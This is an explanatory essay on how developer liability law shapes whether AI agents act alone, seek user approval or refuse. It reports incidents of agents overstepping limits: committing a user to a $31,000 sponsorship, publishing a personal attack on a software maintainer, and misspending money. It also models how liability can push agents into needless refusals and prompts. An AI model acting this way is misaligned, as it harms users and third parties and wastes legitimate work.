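# How developer liability for autonomous actions changes what an AI defers to users

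## What liability is and how an AI hands a decision back

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Most discussion of AI and liability concerns tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, even without a contract between them. The subject has become pressing with AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions as well as produce text, such as making payments, sending messages or deleting files. An agent's developer, meaning the company that trains the model or builds the agent, decides in advance which actions the agent takes alone, which it refers to the user and which it refuses. A developer that expects to pay for the agent's mistakes has a reason to make those choices differently, though it is not obvious how they would change.

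Suppose a user tells an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent can buy a ticket, pick one and ask before paying, list some flights and leave the booking to the user, or decline the job. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses almost the same request as an example, in which the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the purchase without further input from the user. According to ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a policy report on harms from agents, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly misspent someone's money without authorisation.

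### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Negligence is the default rule. A company is negligent when it fails to take reasonable care and the failure causes harm. A developer that tested its booking agent properly and gave it sensible spending limits would therefore not normally be liable in negligence for an occasional mistake. The company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to an article in Lawfare, the duty does not come from a contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it.

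Under strict liability, someone whose activity causes harm must pay for it even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person who blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a pet tiger.

Product liability makes a seller legally responsible for harm caused by a defect in its product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a non-binding summary of the law, recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle, and the seller is liable even if the seller took all possible care. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based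 on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints these definitions.

Design defects probably matter most for the booking agent, because "it should have asked before paying" is a claim about an alternative design. A confirmation step is cheap to build and easy for a plaintiff to identify. Strict liability for designs and warnings is also less strict than its name suggests. Sharkey (2024) writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most American courts judge designs by weighing risks against benefits and judge warnings by reasonableness, which brings both close to negligence.

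Product liability may not cover an AI agent at all. Courts have traditionally exempted services from strict liability, and Sharkey includes human travel agents among the occupations that benefit. She argues that AI should count as a product anyway, because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that product liability also consistently excludes purely economic loss and that negligence law sometimes limits recovery for it. A user stuck with the wrong $640 ticket may therefore have a contract claim but very little in tort, whereas a burned hand or a wrecked car would not be a purely economic loss.

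### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Up to four parties can be involved: the developer, the deployer, the user and the victim. The deployer is the business that puts the AI system into service, such as a travel site that runs the agent under its own brand. One company may be both developer and deployer. The user gives the instruction. The victim is whoever suffers the harm, and may be the user or a stranger.

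Suppose the trip includes a ferry. The user has told the agent that they are bringing a spare e-bike battery, but the agent declares no dangerous goods on the booking form, so the crew don't stow the battery safely. It catches fire and burns another passenger, who had ignored a call to stand back. The passenger's loss is $100,000. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the user, who packed the battery carelessly, and 10% to the injured passenger.

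Comparative fault divides a loss among the parties by their percentage of fault. The passenger bears $10,000 and can recover $90,000, but a further rule determines who owes that money. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* explains that under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable loss from any one liable defendant. That defendant can then try to recover the other's share, but is left bearing it if the other has no money.

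| Rule | Developer pays | User pays | Passenger bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, user can pay | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Several liability, user has no money | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, user has no money | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

The last row is the old rule that any fault by the victim defeats a negligence claim. It survives in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most cases, Washington, D.C. According to Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, the argument for joint and several liability is that leaving an innocent person unpaid is worse than making a slightly responsible defendant who has the money pay more than their share. Most states have nonetheless modified joint and several liability.

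Most states also bar plaintiffs from recovering anything if they carry too much of the fault. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026, lists the threshold as 50% in some states and 51% in others. Some states apply it only to negligence claims. If the battery burned the user instead, again causing a $100,000 loss, and the jury put 45% of the fault on the user, the developer would owe $55,000. If the user had clicked "approve" on the booking, and the click persuaded the jury to raise the user's share to 55%, the developer would owe nothing in most states.

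When the victim is a stranger, the same click reduces the developer's liability much less. Suppose it moves ten points of fault from the developer to the user, making the split 50, 40 and 10. The passenger's own share has not changed, so the shift triggers no threshold. If the user is penniless, the developer still pays $90,000 under joint and several liability. Under several liability, it pays $50,000 instead of $60,000, and the burned passenger, who never saw the prompt or agreed to anything, bears the $10,000 difference.

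Consent explains part of the difference. People can accept a risk to their own money or safety, but they cannot accept it on behalf of someone else. Yao applies this to users who knowingly switch an agent into autonomous mode. An informed and specific choice may raise the user's share of fault, but it is not blanket permission for legally consequential acts such as defaming a third party. He analyses two incidents from early 2026, one that harmed the user and one that harmed a third party. In the first, an agent told to arrange meetings or a speaking slot at Davos committed its user overnight to a sponsorship of about $31,000. In the second, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Prior approval from the person running the agent would have mattered a good deal in the Davos case, but it is hard to see why it should have bound the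 maintainer.

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion by considering incentives. People who choose to rely on an agent have a reason to do so carefully if they bear some of the loss, provided they have decent information about its limits. A cyclist or a patient who does not know that an AI is involved cannot adjust their behavior, so leaving the loss on them achieves nothing.

### Ways of handing a decision back

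Deferral means leaving a decision to the user. Its several forms differ in how much of the work the AI hands over with the decision.

- An **approval request** is a prompt asking the user to confirm a specific action before the agent takes it. The user says yes or no, and the agent does the buying.
- A **handover** returns control to the person while a task is under way. The booking agent fills in the passenger details, stops at the payment page and leaves the rest to the user. A car that tells its driver to take over is doing the same thing with less time to spare.
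- **Advice without action** leaves both the choice and the execution to the user, as when the agent only lists flights.

Some products offer these as settings. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows with AI agents, the "assist" setting has the agent propose changes that the user then applies. Under "approve", the default, the agent makes changes itself but needs confirmation for riskier steps, including every workflow submission. Under "autopilot", it needs no confirmation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies systems by the user's role. A collaborator can take control at any point, an approver is contacted only when the agent fails or reaches a consequential step, and an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

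Refusal differs from handing a decision back because the agent declines the task, and the user can't complete it through the agent either. For a plane ticket, the practical difference between a refusal and a list of flights can be small, since the user may still book on the airline's website. The difference is larger when the user has no other way to get the task done.

An agent can warn a user without handing back the decision. For example, it can mention that a fare is non-refundable and then buy the ticket without asking. Developers often put a warning inside an approval request, which makes the two easy to confuse, but omitting them leads to different legal complaints. A missing warning is a defect in its own right, while a missing approval step would be challenged as a flaw in the product's design.

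### Caution, paternalism and blame shifting

Defensive behaviour is anything an actor does to reduce its own legal exposure, whether or not it also reduces expected harm. A developer worried about liability could have its AI ask for approval more often, hand more decisions back to users, or refuse more requests, and each of these changes might be good or bad for everyone else.

**Useful caution** is a step that lowers expected harm without demanding too much time or money. Expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause. If the agent picks the wrong date once in fifty bookings and a wrong ticket costs $600, the expected loss is $12 per booking. A confirmation prompt that catches half of those errors saves an average of $6 per booking and takes the user a few seconds, which seems worthwhile. For a $3 bus fare, the same prompt saves an average of three cents.

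Approval prompts can also stop good actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's requests. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests and 92% of harmless ones. People whose prompt also showed their original instruction and the combined consequence of the agent's steps approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of harmless ones. The exact figures are shaky because only 20 people saw each version, but the large drop in unsafe approvals seems worth the smaller drop in harmless ones.

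**Paternalism** is overriding or restricting a user's choice for the user's own good. An agent is paternalistic if it refuses to buy a non-refundable fare for someone who has read the terms and wants it. Refusing to sign a false dangerous-goods declaration is not paternalistic, because the aim is to protect the other passengers. Motive can be hard to judge, since a developer that refuses out of fear of lawsuits may well describe the refusal as protecting the user, and the user cannot tell the difference. It is therefore more practical to look at whether the agent overrode the user's choice.

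**Blame shifting** is arranging a decision so that fault falls on the user without giving the user real power to prevent the harm. It can happen without anyone at the developer intending it. Users have real power only if they can see what is about to happen, can tell that it is wrong, and have the time and means to stop it. Tort scholars use a related idea, the "cheapest cost avoider", which Sharkey describes as the party that could most readily take measures to avoid the harm. If the developer could have prevented a loss with a spending cap, and the user could have prevented it only by guessing at something off-screen, the developer was better placed to prevent it, even if the user clicked to approve the action.

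Before booking the conference flight, an AI might ask, "Book this trip? 14 May, $640, non-refundable." The prompt is a useful precaution here because the user knows the date and the budget and can see a mistake in either on the screen. A user who approves the wrong date deserves some of the blame because they had an easy chance to catch the mistake.

If the same prompt appears before the ferry booking, the user cannot catch the false declaration, because the agent made it on a form several steps earlier and the prompt does not mention it. The prompt therefore does not prevent fires, but it does record the user's approval. The developer can later use that record to argue that the user should bear a larger share of the liability, which leaves the passenger with less compensation if the user cannot pay. Adding the line "I have declared no dangerous goods" would make the prompt a precaution again.

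Even the flight prompt can stop being a useful check if users see it too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise face each session. Less technical users did no better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Among those who had set standing rules in advance, 148 actions beyond the user's request went through, and users had personally approved 133 of them. A log would record all 133 approvals as consent, and some may have been, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep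 work moving.

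## When a user's approval reduces the developer's liability

An approval log's value to the developer in court depends mostly on who was harmed. The user's approval can sharply reduce what the developer owes, occasionally to nothing, if that user is also the victim, but it usually makes little difference if the victim is someone else. The approval discount is the fall in the developer's share of a loss once the user has approved the action. In the ferry fire, it was about 17% under several liability, which reduced the developer's share from $60,000 to $50,000.

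Courts have little experience with AI agents so far. In a June 2026 review of the field, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says it is unsettled who is responsible for an agent's actions, and expects judges to apply existing doctrines. Many of those doctrines were developed in cases about machinery, drugs and cars, so applying them to a user's click to approve an action takes some guesswork.

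### Approval as proof of care

A developer can offer the approval step as evidence that it took reasonable care, before any question of dividing fault arises. If the jury agrees, a negligence claim fails, whether a user or a third party brought it. Frankfurt Kurnit also expects plaintiffs to argue that an agent was defectively designed because it took high-stakes actions without human approval, and the approval step helps the developer answer that claim.

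A user's approval reduces the developer's liability only if the prompt could have prevented the harm. The ferry prompt never mentioned dangerous goods, so the passenger's lawyer would propose a better prompt as the reasonable alternative design, and would probably succeed. Frankfurt Kurnit also warns that running a fairly autonomous system with limited oversight may look reasonable today and negligent in a few years. Relying on approval prompts could come to look negligent too. If everyone in the industry knows that users approve nearly everything, a developer will struggle to argue that the prompt is a serious safeguard.

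### Blaming the user's act entirely

A superseding cause is a later act so independent and unexpected that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer liable for the harm. The defence is all-or-nothing, so if it succeeds, the developer owes nothing to anyone, including a stranger.

A user's click on "confirm" rarely reduces the developer's liability, because the developer designed the button expecting users to click it. American courts have long held that a defendant stays liable when someone else's careless act was one of the hazards that made the defendant's own conduct negligent. Yan's experiment suggests that careless approval is very predictable.

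The defence looks stronger if the user did something more unusual than clicking to approve. Suppose the agent had spotted the battery and filled in the dangerous-goods form correctly, and the user then deleted the entry and confirmed. A court might well treat that lie as the sole legal cause of the fire. But even serious user error doesn't always clear the developer. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault for a fatal crash, although the driver had his foot on the accelerator.

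The related defence of misuse fits approvals badly, because users are meant to press the button. It suits a user who defeats the safeguard, say by writing a script that presses "approve" all night. Most American courts then ask whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse. Unforeseeable misuse can defeat the whole claim, even a stranger's, while foreseeable misuse usually just raises the user's share of the fault. A developer that ships its own "approve everything" switch would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee people using it.

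### Sharing the fault, and California's AB 316

A user's click probably matters most often under comparative fault, though its effect varies a great deal from state to state. In the version of the fire that burned the user, the click raised the user's share of fault above half. On a negligence claim in Nevada, that would eliminate the developer's $55,000 bill. California doesn't bar recovery at that point, so the bill there would only drop to $45,000.

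In California, the user's click barely reduces what the developer owes a stranger. The state keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but uses several liability for pain and suffering. Suppose the burned passenger has $70,000 in economic losses and $30,000 in pain and suffering, and the user has no money. Without the click, the developer pays $63,000 for the economic losses and $18,000 for pain and suffering. With the click, only the payment for pain and suffering changes, falling to $15,000. The total drops from $81,000 to $78,000, or by less than 4%.

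Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may still present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

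Those exceptions came out of lobbying by the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. They objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI did, even where it bore on causation or on someone else's fault. Senators amended the text in September 2025 to clarify the point. The bill left the approval defence unchanged, and according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), in *AB 316*, there were no examples of a defendant winning with the argument that it removed.

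Preventing developers from blaming the AI may even have made users' approvals more valuable to them. A developer that can't blame the AI has to blame a person if it wants to reduce its share, and the user who approved the action is the obvious candidate. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this worry. In the study, 199 mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, then did so again after being told that an AI cannot legally bear fault. About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI at first. In 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how one counts, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim.

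The rule binds users too. If the burned passenger sues the user, the user cannot argue that the agent filled in the form by itself, but can argue that the developer was mostly at fault.

AB 316 rules out the defense that "the AI acted on its own," but it appears to allow the defense that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do this." In practice, the same evidence can support both. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that autonomy shields the people behind an AI precisely because it makes it harder to tell what was foreseeable. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how judges separate these arguments.

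### Accepting a risk and receiving a warning

Assumption of risk covers people who know about a danger and choose to face it anyway. A user who approves the flight prompt that reads "$640, non-refundable" has accepted the chance of losing the fare. A banner saying that the agent may make mistakes is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't tell the user which mistake to expect. The hidden ferry declaration gives the developer no basis for this defense.

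A user's express agreement to accept a risk can still defeat the user's claim completely where courts will enforce the agreement. Without one, most American courts now treat an unreasonable decision to take a known risk as part of the user's comparative fault, which reduces the damages the developer owes by a percentage. Neither the agreement nor the decision affects a passenger's claim, because the user could not consent for her.

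A warning to the user can also protect the developer against claims by other people. A developer owes a warning to whoever can act on it, which for the battery is the user. A clear message to the user, such as "lithium batteries must be declared", can therefore defeat the passenger's failure-to-warn claim even though she never saw it.

Her design claim would survive. Under the American Law Institute's commentary on product liability, a warning that leaves much of a danger in place is no substitute for designing the danger out when a company can reasonably do so. The booking agent could refuse to submit the form until someone has answered the dangerous-goods question. If that is cheap to build, the warning protects the developer from one claim but not from the more serious design claim.

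### Terms of service

Contract terms protect a developer best against claims for lost money. If its AI books the wrong ticket, the terms can cap what the developer owes or exclude the loss, and courts often enforce such terms within the limits of consumer law. JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

A user's click to approve a purchase can reduce the developer's liability even without a liability clause, because it shows that the user authorised the purchase. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that authority can come from an explicit command or a permission setting, and perhaps from a habit of letting the agent do the same kind of task. If the user in the Davos incident had confirmed the $31,000 sponsorship, they would have found it very hard to deny authorising the deal, and the developer would have had little liability left.

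Disclaimers and waivers mostly don't protect a developer from claims for physical injury. Under the American Law Institute's product rules, they do not reduce an otherwise valid claim that a new product harmed someone. California courts also refuse to enforce releases of liability for fraud or gross negligence.

The developer's terms cannot limit a claim by a third party who never agreed to them. But they can include an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to repay the developer for claims that others bring. If a court enforces the clause and the user has the money, the developer's final cost could fall to zero while the third party is still paid in full. Both conditions are doubtful when the user is an ordinary consumer.

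In a recent case about shopping agents, users' permission also did not affect a third party's rights. Perplexity's Comet agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request and bought things for them. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered a preliminary halt, reasoning that Comet had the users' permission but lacked Amazon's. The case concerned computer-access law, and Perplexity's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in June.

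### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Contracts between businesses differ because both sides can usually bargain. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to make human oversight a condition of the sale, so that a customer who skips it is responsible for the result. Colorado has now limited this kind of bargaining for one class of claim.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers discrimination claims over decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters in which an automated system played a material part. Courts must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A contract clause that makes one side cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct is void, though both may buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability provisions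 may push companies towards the governance measures that legislators had just removed from the law's explicit requirements. The rule applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

In return, the developer is liable under this rule only where the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. This resembles the misuse defence, except that it doesn't matter whether the misuse was foreseeable. For example, the manual for a tool that screens job applicants might require a trained person to review every rejection. If an employer uses the tool to reject people automatically, the developer can argue that this was never a documented use. Developers therefore have a good reason to write human review into the manual, whether or not they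 expect anyone to do it.

The same law has an unusually demanding definition of a real review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system, be trained, look at the relevant evidence and not default to the system's output. A person who clicks "reject" four hundred times in an afternoon would fall far short of this standard. The definition governs a consumer's right to have a bad decision reconsidered. It has no formal role in dividing fault, though lawyers will probably use it for that too.

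### The EU's new product rules

A user's click of approval does less to reduce the developer's liability in Europe. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, software, including AI, will count as a product in the EU. That question is still open in the United States, where the American Law Institute's definition of a product starts from "tangible personal property". A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, as ActuIA explains. That includes a travel site that rebrands someone else's agent, and the developer of a defective model inside it can also be liable. Victims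 can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so contract law still governs the $640 ticket.

Proof becomes easier for claimants, although they must still show a defect, damage and a link between the two. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions. Claimants have an obvious reason to request approval logs, which may not help the developer. For example, a log showing that users approve 99% of prompts within two seconds is fairly good evidence that the prompts don't work as a safeguard.

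The directive explicitly treats injured users and injured strangers differently. If the injured person was partly at fault, the court may reduce or refuse compensation, so a user who clicked carelessly and was injured can lose some or all of the claim. If a third party contributed to the harm, the developer's liability to the victim stays the same. The user who clicked is a third party in the burned ferry passenger's claim. Assuming that the agent was defective and that the court deducts 10% for the passenger's own fault, the developer owes the passenger $90,000 whether or not the user clicked. The developer can try to recover part of that from the user under national law.

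A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, and a warning does not excuse a product that is otherwise defective. The developer can still argue that an agent that asks clearly at the right moment is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If so, the agent is not defective and the developer owes nothing under the directive.

A directive reaches private companies through national law, and it is unlikely that all 27 member states will finish on time. The delay would have a limited effect on approvals, because the 1985 rules already prevent a producer from reducing a victim's claim by blaming a third party and ban contracting out of liability. A late country would mainly lack the directive's clear coverage of software and its easier proof. Separate AI liability rules might fill gaps the directive leaves, but members of the European Parliament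 are split over reviving them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### "Users can check for themselves"

National law outside the directive also matters, and a German court has already considered a weaker version of the approval defence. On 28 May 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. These had stated that a Munich publishing house was known for dubious business practices and had linked it to unrelated companies. The summary's top source was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publisher.

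Google argued that users could check the AI summary by following its links, and knew they had to because nobody should trust AI output blindly. The judges accepted that users might well be able to check, but held Google liable anyway, reasoning that a false statement does not become acceptable because further research could expose it. They compared the summary to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. The summary made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

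That last remark applies to agents. People use a booking agent so they don't have to read the ferry company's forms, so a developer that defends itself by saying the user should have read them implies that its product has little use.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. It is an interim injunction about a company's reputation and awarded no damages, and Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. The publisher had complained to Google before suing, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had to check its summaries before anyone objected. The case also did not involve a user clicking "confirm", and a user who approves a specific, visible action has done more than a reader who fails to follow a link. A prominent warning might also have weakened part of the court's reasoning.

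Other courts are moving in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the Air Canada case, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have followed a link to the correct fare policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about $812. The argument that someone should have checked the AI's output can therefore fail even against a user who had the chance to check it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) defends these outcomes because companies would have a reason to replace accountable people with AI if a faulty AI excused its owner.

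### Negligence or strict liability in American courts

How much a user's approval protects a developer in the United States also depends on whether courts apply strict liability or negligence, which is disputed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that he doubts American judges would hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the judges consider the technology useful to society. Plaintiffs would then have to show that the company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

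Weil disagrees about what existing law allows, and has argued that courts could treat the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, want to go further and replace the causation inquiry with strict or no-fault schemes. They argue that human and machine contributions to an agent's behaviour are often too entangled to separate. If that is right, a jury asked whether the user's click deserves 30% or 40% of the fault would have no correct answer to give.

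These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Calo is predicting what judges will do while Mukherjee and Chang are proposing what the law should be. As a prediction, Calo's view seems more likely to be right, since judges rarely extend strict liability to a popular technology without legislation. Even the product liability claims now before American courts mostly depend on whether a design was reasonable.

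Under negligence, a good approval step might persuade the jury that the developer was careful, which would cut its bill for the ferry fire from $60,000 to nothing. Under strict liability, care is no defence, though the user's approval could still shift ten percentage points of fault to the user, saving the developer $10,000 at most. Strict liability would therefore remove much of the legal reward for asking, but the developer would still have good reason to ask when asking prevents fires.

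The discounts below assume that the user saw a prompt and approved the action.

| Route | Discount if the user is the victim | Discount if a stranger is the victim | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of reasonable care | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Whether the prompt could have prevented the harm; no help under strict liability |
| Superseding cause | 100% or nothing, usually nothing | Same | Whether the user's act was extraordinary |
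| Misuse | Up to 100%, rarely for a click | Same | Whether the developer should have foreseen it |
| Comparative fault (US) | 18% in the California example, 100% in the Nevada one | About 17% under several liability; as low as zero under joint and several liability | State rules and the user's money |
| Assumption of risk | Up to 100% with an express agreement, otherwise a percentage | None | Whether the user knew of the specific risk |
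| Warning | Up to 100% of the warning claim, little of the design claim | Usually the same | Whether a safer design was feasible |
| Contract terms | Up to 100% for lost money, little or nothing for injury | None, though the developer may recover from the user | Consumer law and the type of loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | From nothing to 100% | None | Whether the injured person was at fault |

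## How liability changes the choice between acting, asking and refusing

A developer that knows roughly how much a user's approval would save it in court can design its agent with that saving in mind. A small cost model shows how this might change the agent's behaviour by comparing each choice's cost to the developer with its total cost to everyone. When the choice that costs the developer least is not the one with the lowest total cost, the developer has a reason to build an agent that asks too often, asks too rarely or refuses work worth doing.

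Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model that reviews each step an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse.

### A $1,000 mistake

Suppose an agent buys spare parts for household appliances, and a user asks it for a washing-machine hose. The wrong hose will leak and do $1,000 of damage to the user's kitchen. The agent picks the wrong one 0.1% of the time for a common machine and 1% of the time for an old machine with poor documentation.

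The model uses the following quantities.

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, and *H* is the harm if it is ($1,000).
- *c* is the value of the time a user spends answering an approval request ($2). The developer feels only a fraction *k* of that, because a few annoyed users leave. Here *kc* is $0.50.
- *d* is the share of errors that the user catches when asked (30%).
- *a* is the developer's share of the loss if the agent acts alone, and *b* is its share if the user approved.
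- *m* is the profit that the developer gives up by refusing ($3), and *V* is the full value of the task to everyone, including that profit ($20).

| Choice | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *apH* | *pH* |
| Ask | *kc* + *b*(1 − *d*)*pH* | *c* + (1 − *d*)*pH* |
| Refuse | *m* | *V* |

When the agent asks, the user stops 30% of the mistakes, so 70% of the expected harm remains and the developer pays its share *b* of that. The expected harm *pH* is $1 for the common machine and $10 for the old one, which gives these costs:

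| Whose costs | Machine | Act | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | Common | $1.00 | $2.70 | $20 | Act |
| Society | Old | $10.00 | $9.00 | $20 | Ask |
| Developer, no liability (*a* = *b* = 0) | Common | $0 | $0.50 | $3 | Act |
| Developer, no liability (*a* = *b* = 0) | Old | $0 | $0.50 | $3 | Act |
| Developer, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 | Common | $1.00 | $0.64 | $3 | Ask |
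| Developer, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 | Old | $10.00 | $1.90 | $3 | Ask |
| Developer, *a* = *b* = 1 | Common | $1.00 | $1.20 | $3 | Act |
| Developer, *a* = *b* = 1 | Old | $10.00 | $7.50 | $3 | Refuse |

With no liability, the developer never has the agent ask, because mistakes cost the developer nothing and questions annoy customers. If the developer pays the whole loss when the agent acts alone but only 20% when the user has approved the action, it has the agent ask about every hose. For the common machine, asking saves the developer 36 cents but costs society $1.70.

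Under full liability with no approval discount, the agent no longer asks the pointless question about the common machine, but the developer now has it refuse to buy a hose for the old one. The developer loses $3 of profit by refusing, but it would expect to lose $7.50 by accepting the task. The refusal is wasteful because the task is worth $20 and costs society only $9 when the agent asks first.

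The developer can fix this by charging $5 more for old machines, which raises its profit to $8 and makes asking cheaper than refusing. The user still comes out about $10 ahead after paying the developer and spending $2 of time, and in effect gets insurance against damage to the kitchen floor. But the developer has to know which machines are risky and be able to charge more for them, which is awkward if it sells the agent on a flat monthly subscription.

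### How much risk justifies a question

Society should prefer asking to acting when *c* + (1 − *d*)*pH* is less than *pH*. Subtracting (1 − *d*)*pH* from both sides leaves *c* < *dpH*, so asking is worthwhile when

*pH* > *c*/*d*, which is $2/0.3, or $6.67.

The same steps with the developer's costs give

*pH* > *kc*/(*a* − *b*(1 − *d*)),

provided the bottom of the fraction is positive. With *a* = *b* = 1, the developer starts asking at $1.67 of expected harm. With *b* = 0.2, it starts at $0.58. Adding the points at which refusal becomes cheapest gives the full range of behaviour.

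| | Act if expected harm is | Ask if it is | Refuse if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Below $6.67 | $6.67 to $25.71 | Above $25.71 |
| *a* = *b* = 0 | Any amount | Never | Never |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 | Below $0.58 | $0.58 to $17.86 | Above $17.86 |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | Below $1.67 | $1.67 to $3.57 | Above $3.57 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.25 | Below $6.67 | $6.67 to $14.29 | Above $14.29 |

The developer asks too often here for two separate reasons. It bears only a quarter of the cost of the user's wasted time, so even without an approval discount it starts asking at a quarter of the right level of risk. The 80% discount then cuts that threshold by almost another two thirds. Fixing only one of these leaves the other in place. A developer that bore the full $2 cost of the user's time but kept the discount would start asking at $2.33 of risk, which is still far too early.

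More liability does not always bring the developer closer to the right choice. Cutting both shares to 25% puts the asking threshold exactly where it is best for society, because the developer then feels the same fraction of the harm as of the user's time. This is a poor reason to cut liability, since victims would be left with most of their losses and the developer would have much less reason to make the agent pick the right hose.

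The approval discount does the most damage when the prompt catches no mistakes. If *d* is zero, as with the ferry prompt that left out dangerous goods, asking is never worthwhile for society. In this model, a developer with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 still asks whenever expected harm exceeds 63 cents. Without the discount (*a* = *b*), it would never ask, because the prompt would add a cost without reducing its liability. Repeated prompts tend to lower *d*, which makes the problem more likely in practice.

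The discount also reduces the developer's incentive to improve a prompt. A clear picture of the hose fitting might raise *d* from 30% to 60%, saving society $3 on each order for an old machine. A developer with no approval discount would save the full $3, but one that pays only 20% after approval would save 60 cents.

An 80% discount is large compared with the one in the ferry fire, where the victim was a stranger. That fire's fault shares, combined with the hose example's other numbers, give an asking threshold of $2.00 under several liability and $1.89 under California's mixed rule. When the user was the victim in Nevada, approval cut the developer's share from 55% to nothing, which gives a threshold of 91 cents. If approval always eliminated the claim, asking would cost the developer 50 cents however dangerous the task, so it would never refuse anything and would keep selling hoses so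 risky that nobody should buy them.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice-driven agents, reaches a similar formula by adapting a rule under which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low for the stakes. If a question settles all doubt, the agent should act only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*), where *κ* is the effort of asking, *G* is the gain from doing the right thing and *C* is the loss from doing the wrong one. This matches the hose model with *d* = 1, where asking is best for society once the chance of error passes 0.2%. Real users catch only some errors, so the right threshold in the hose example is higher, at 0.67%.

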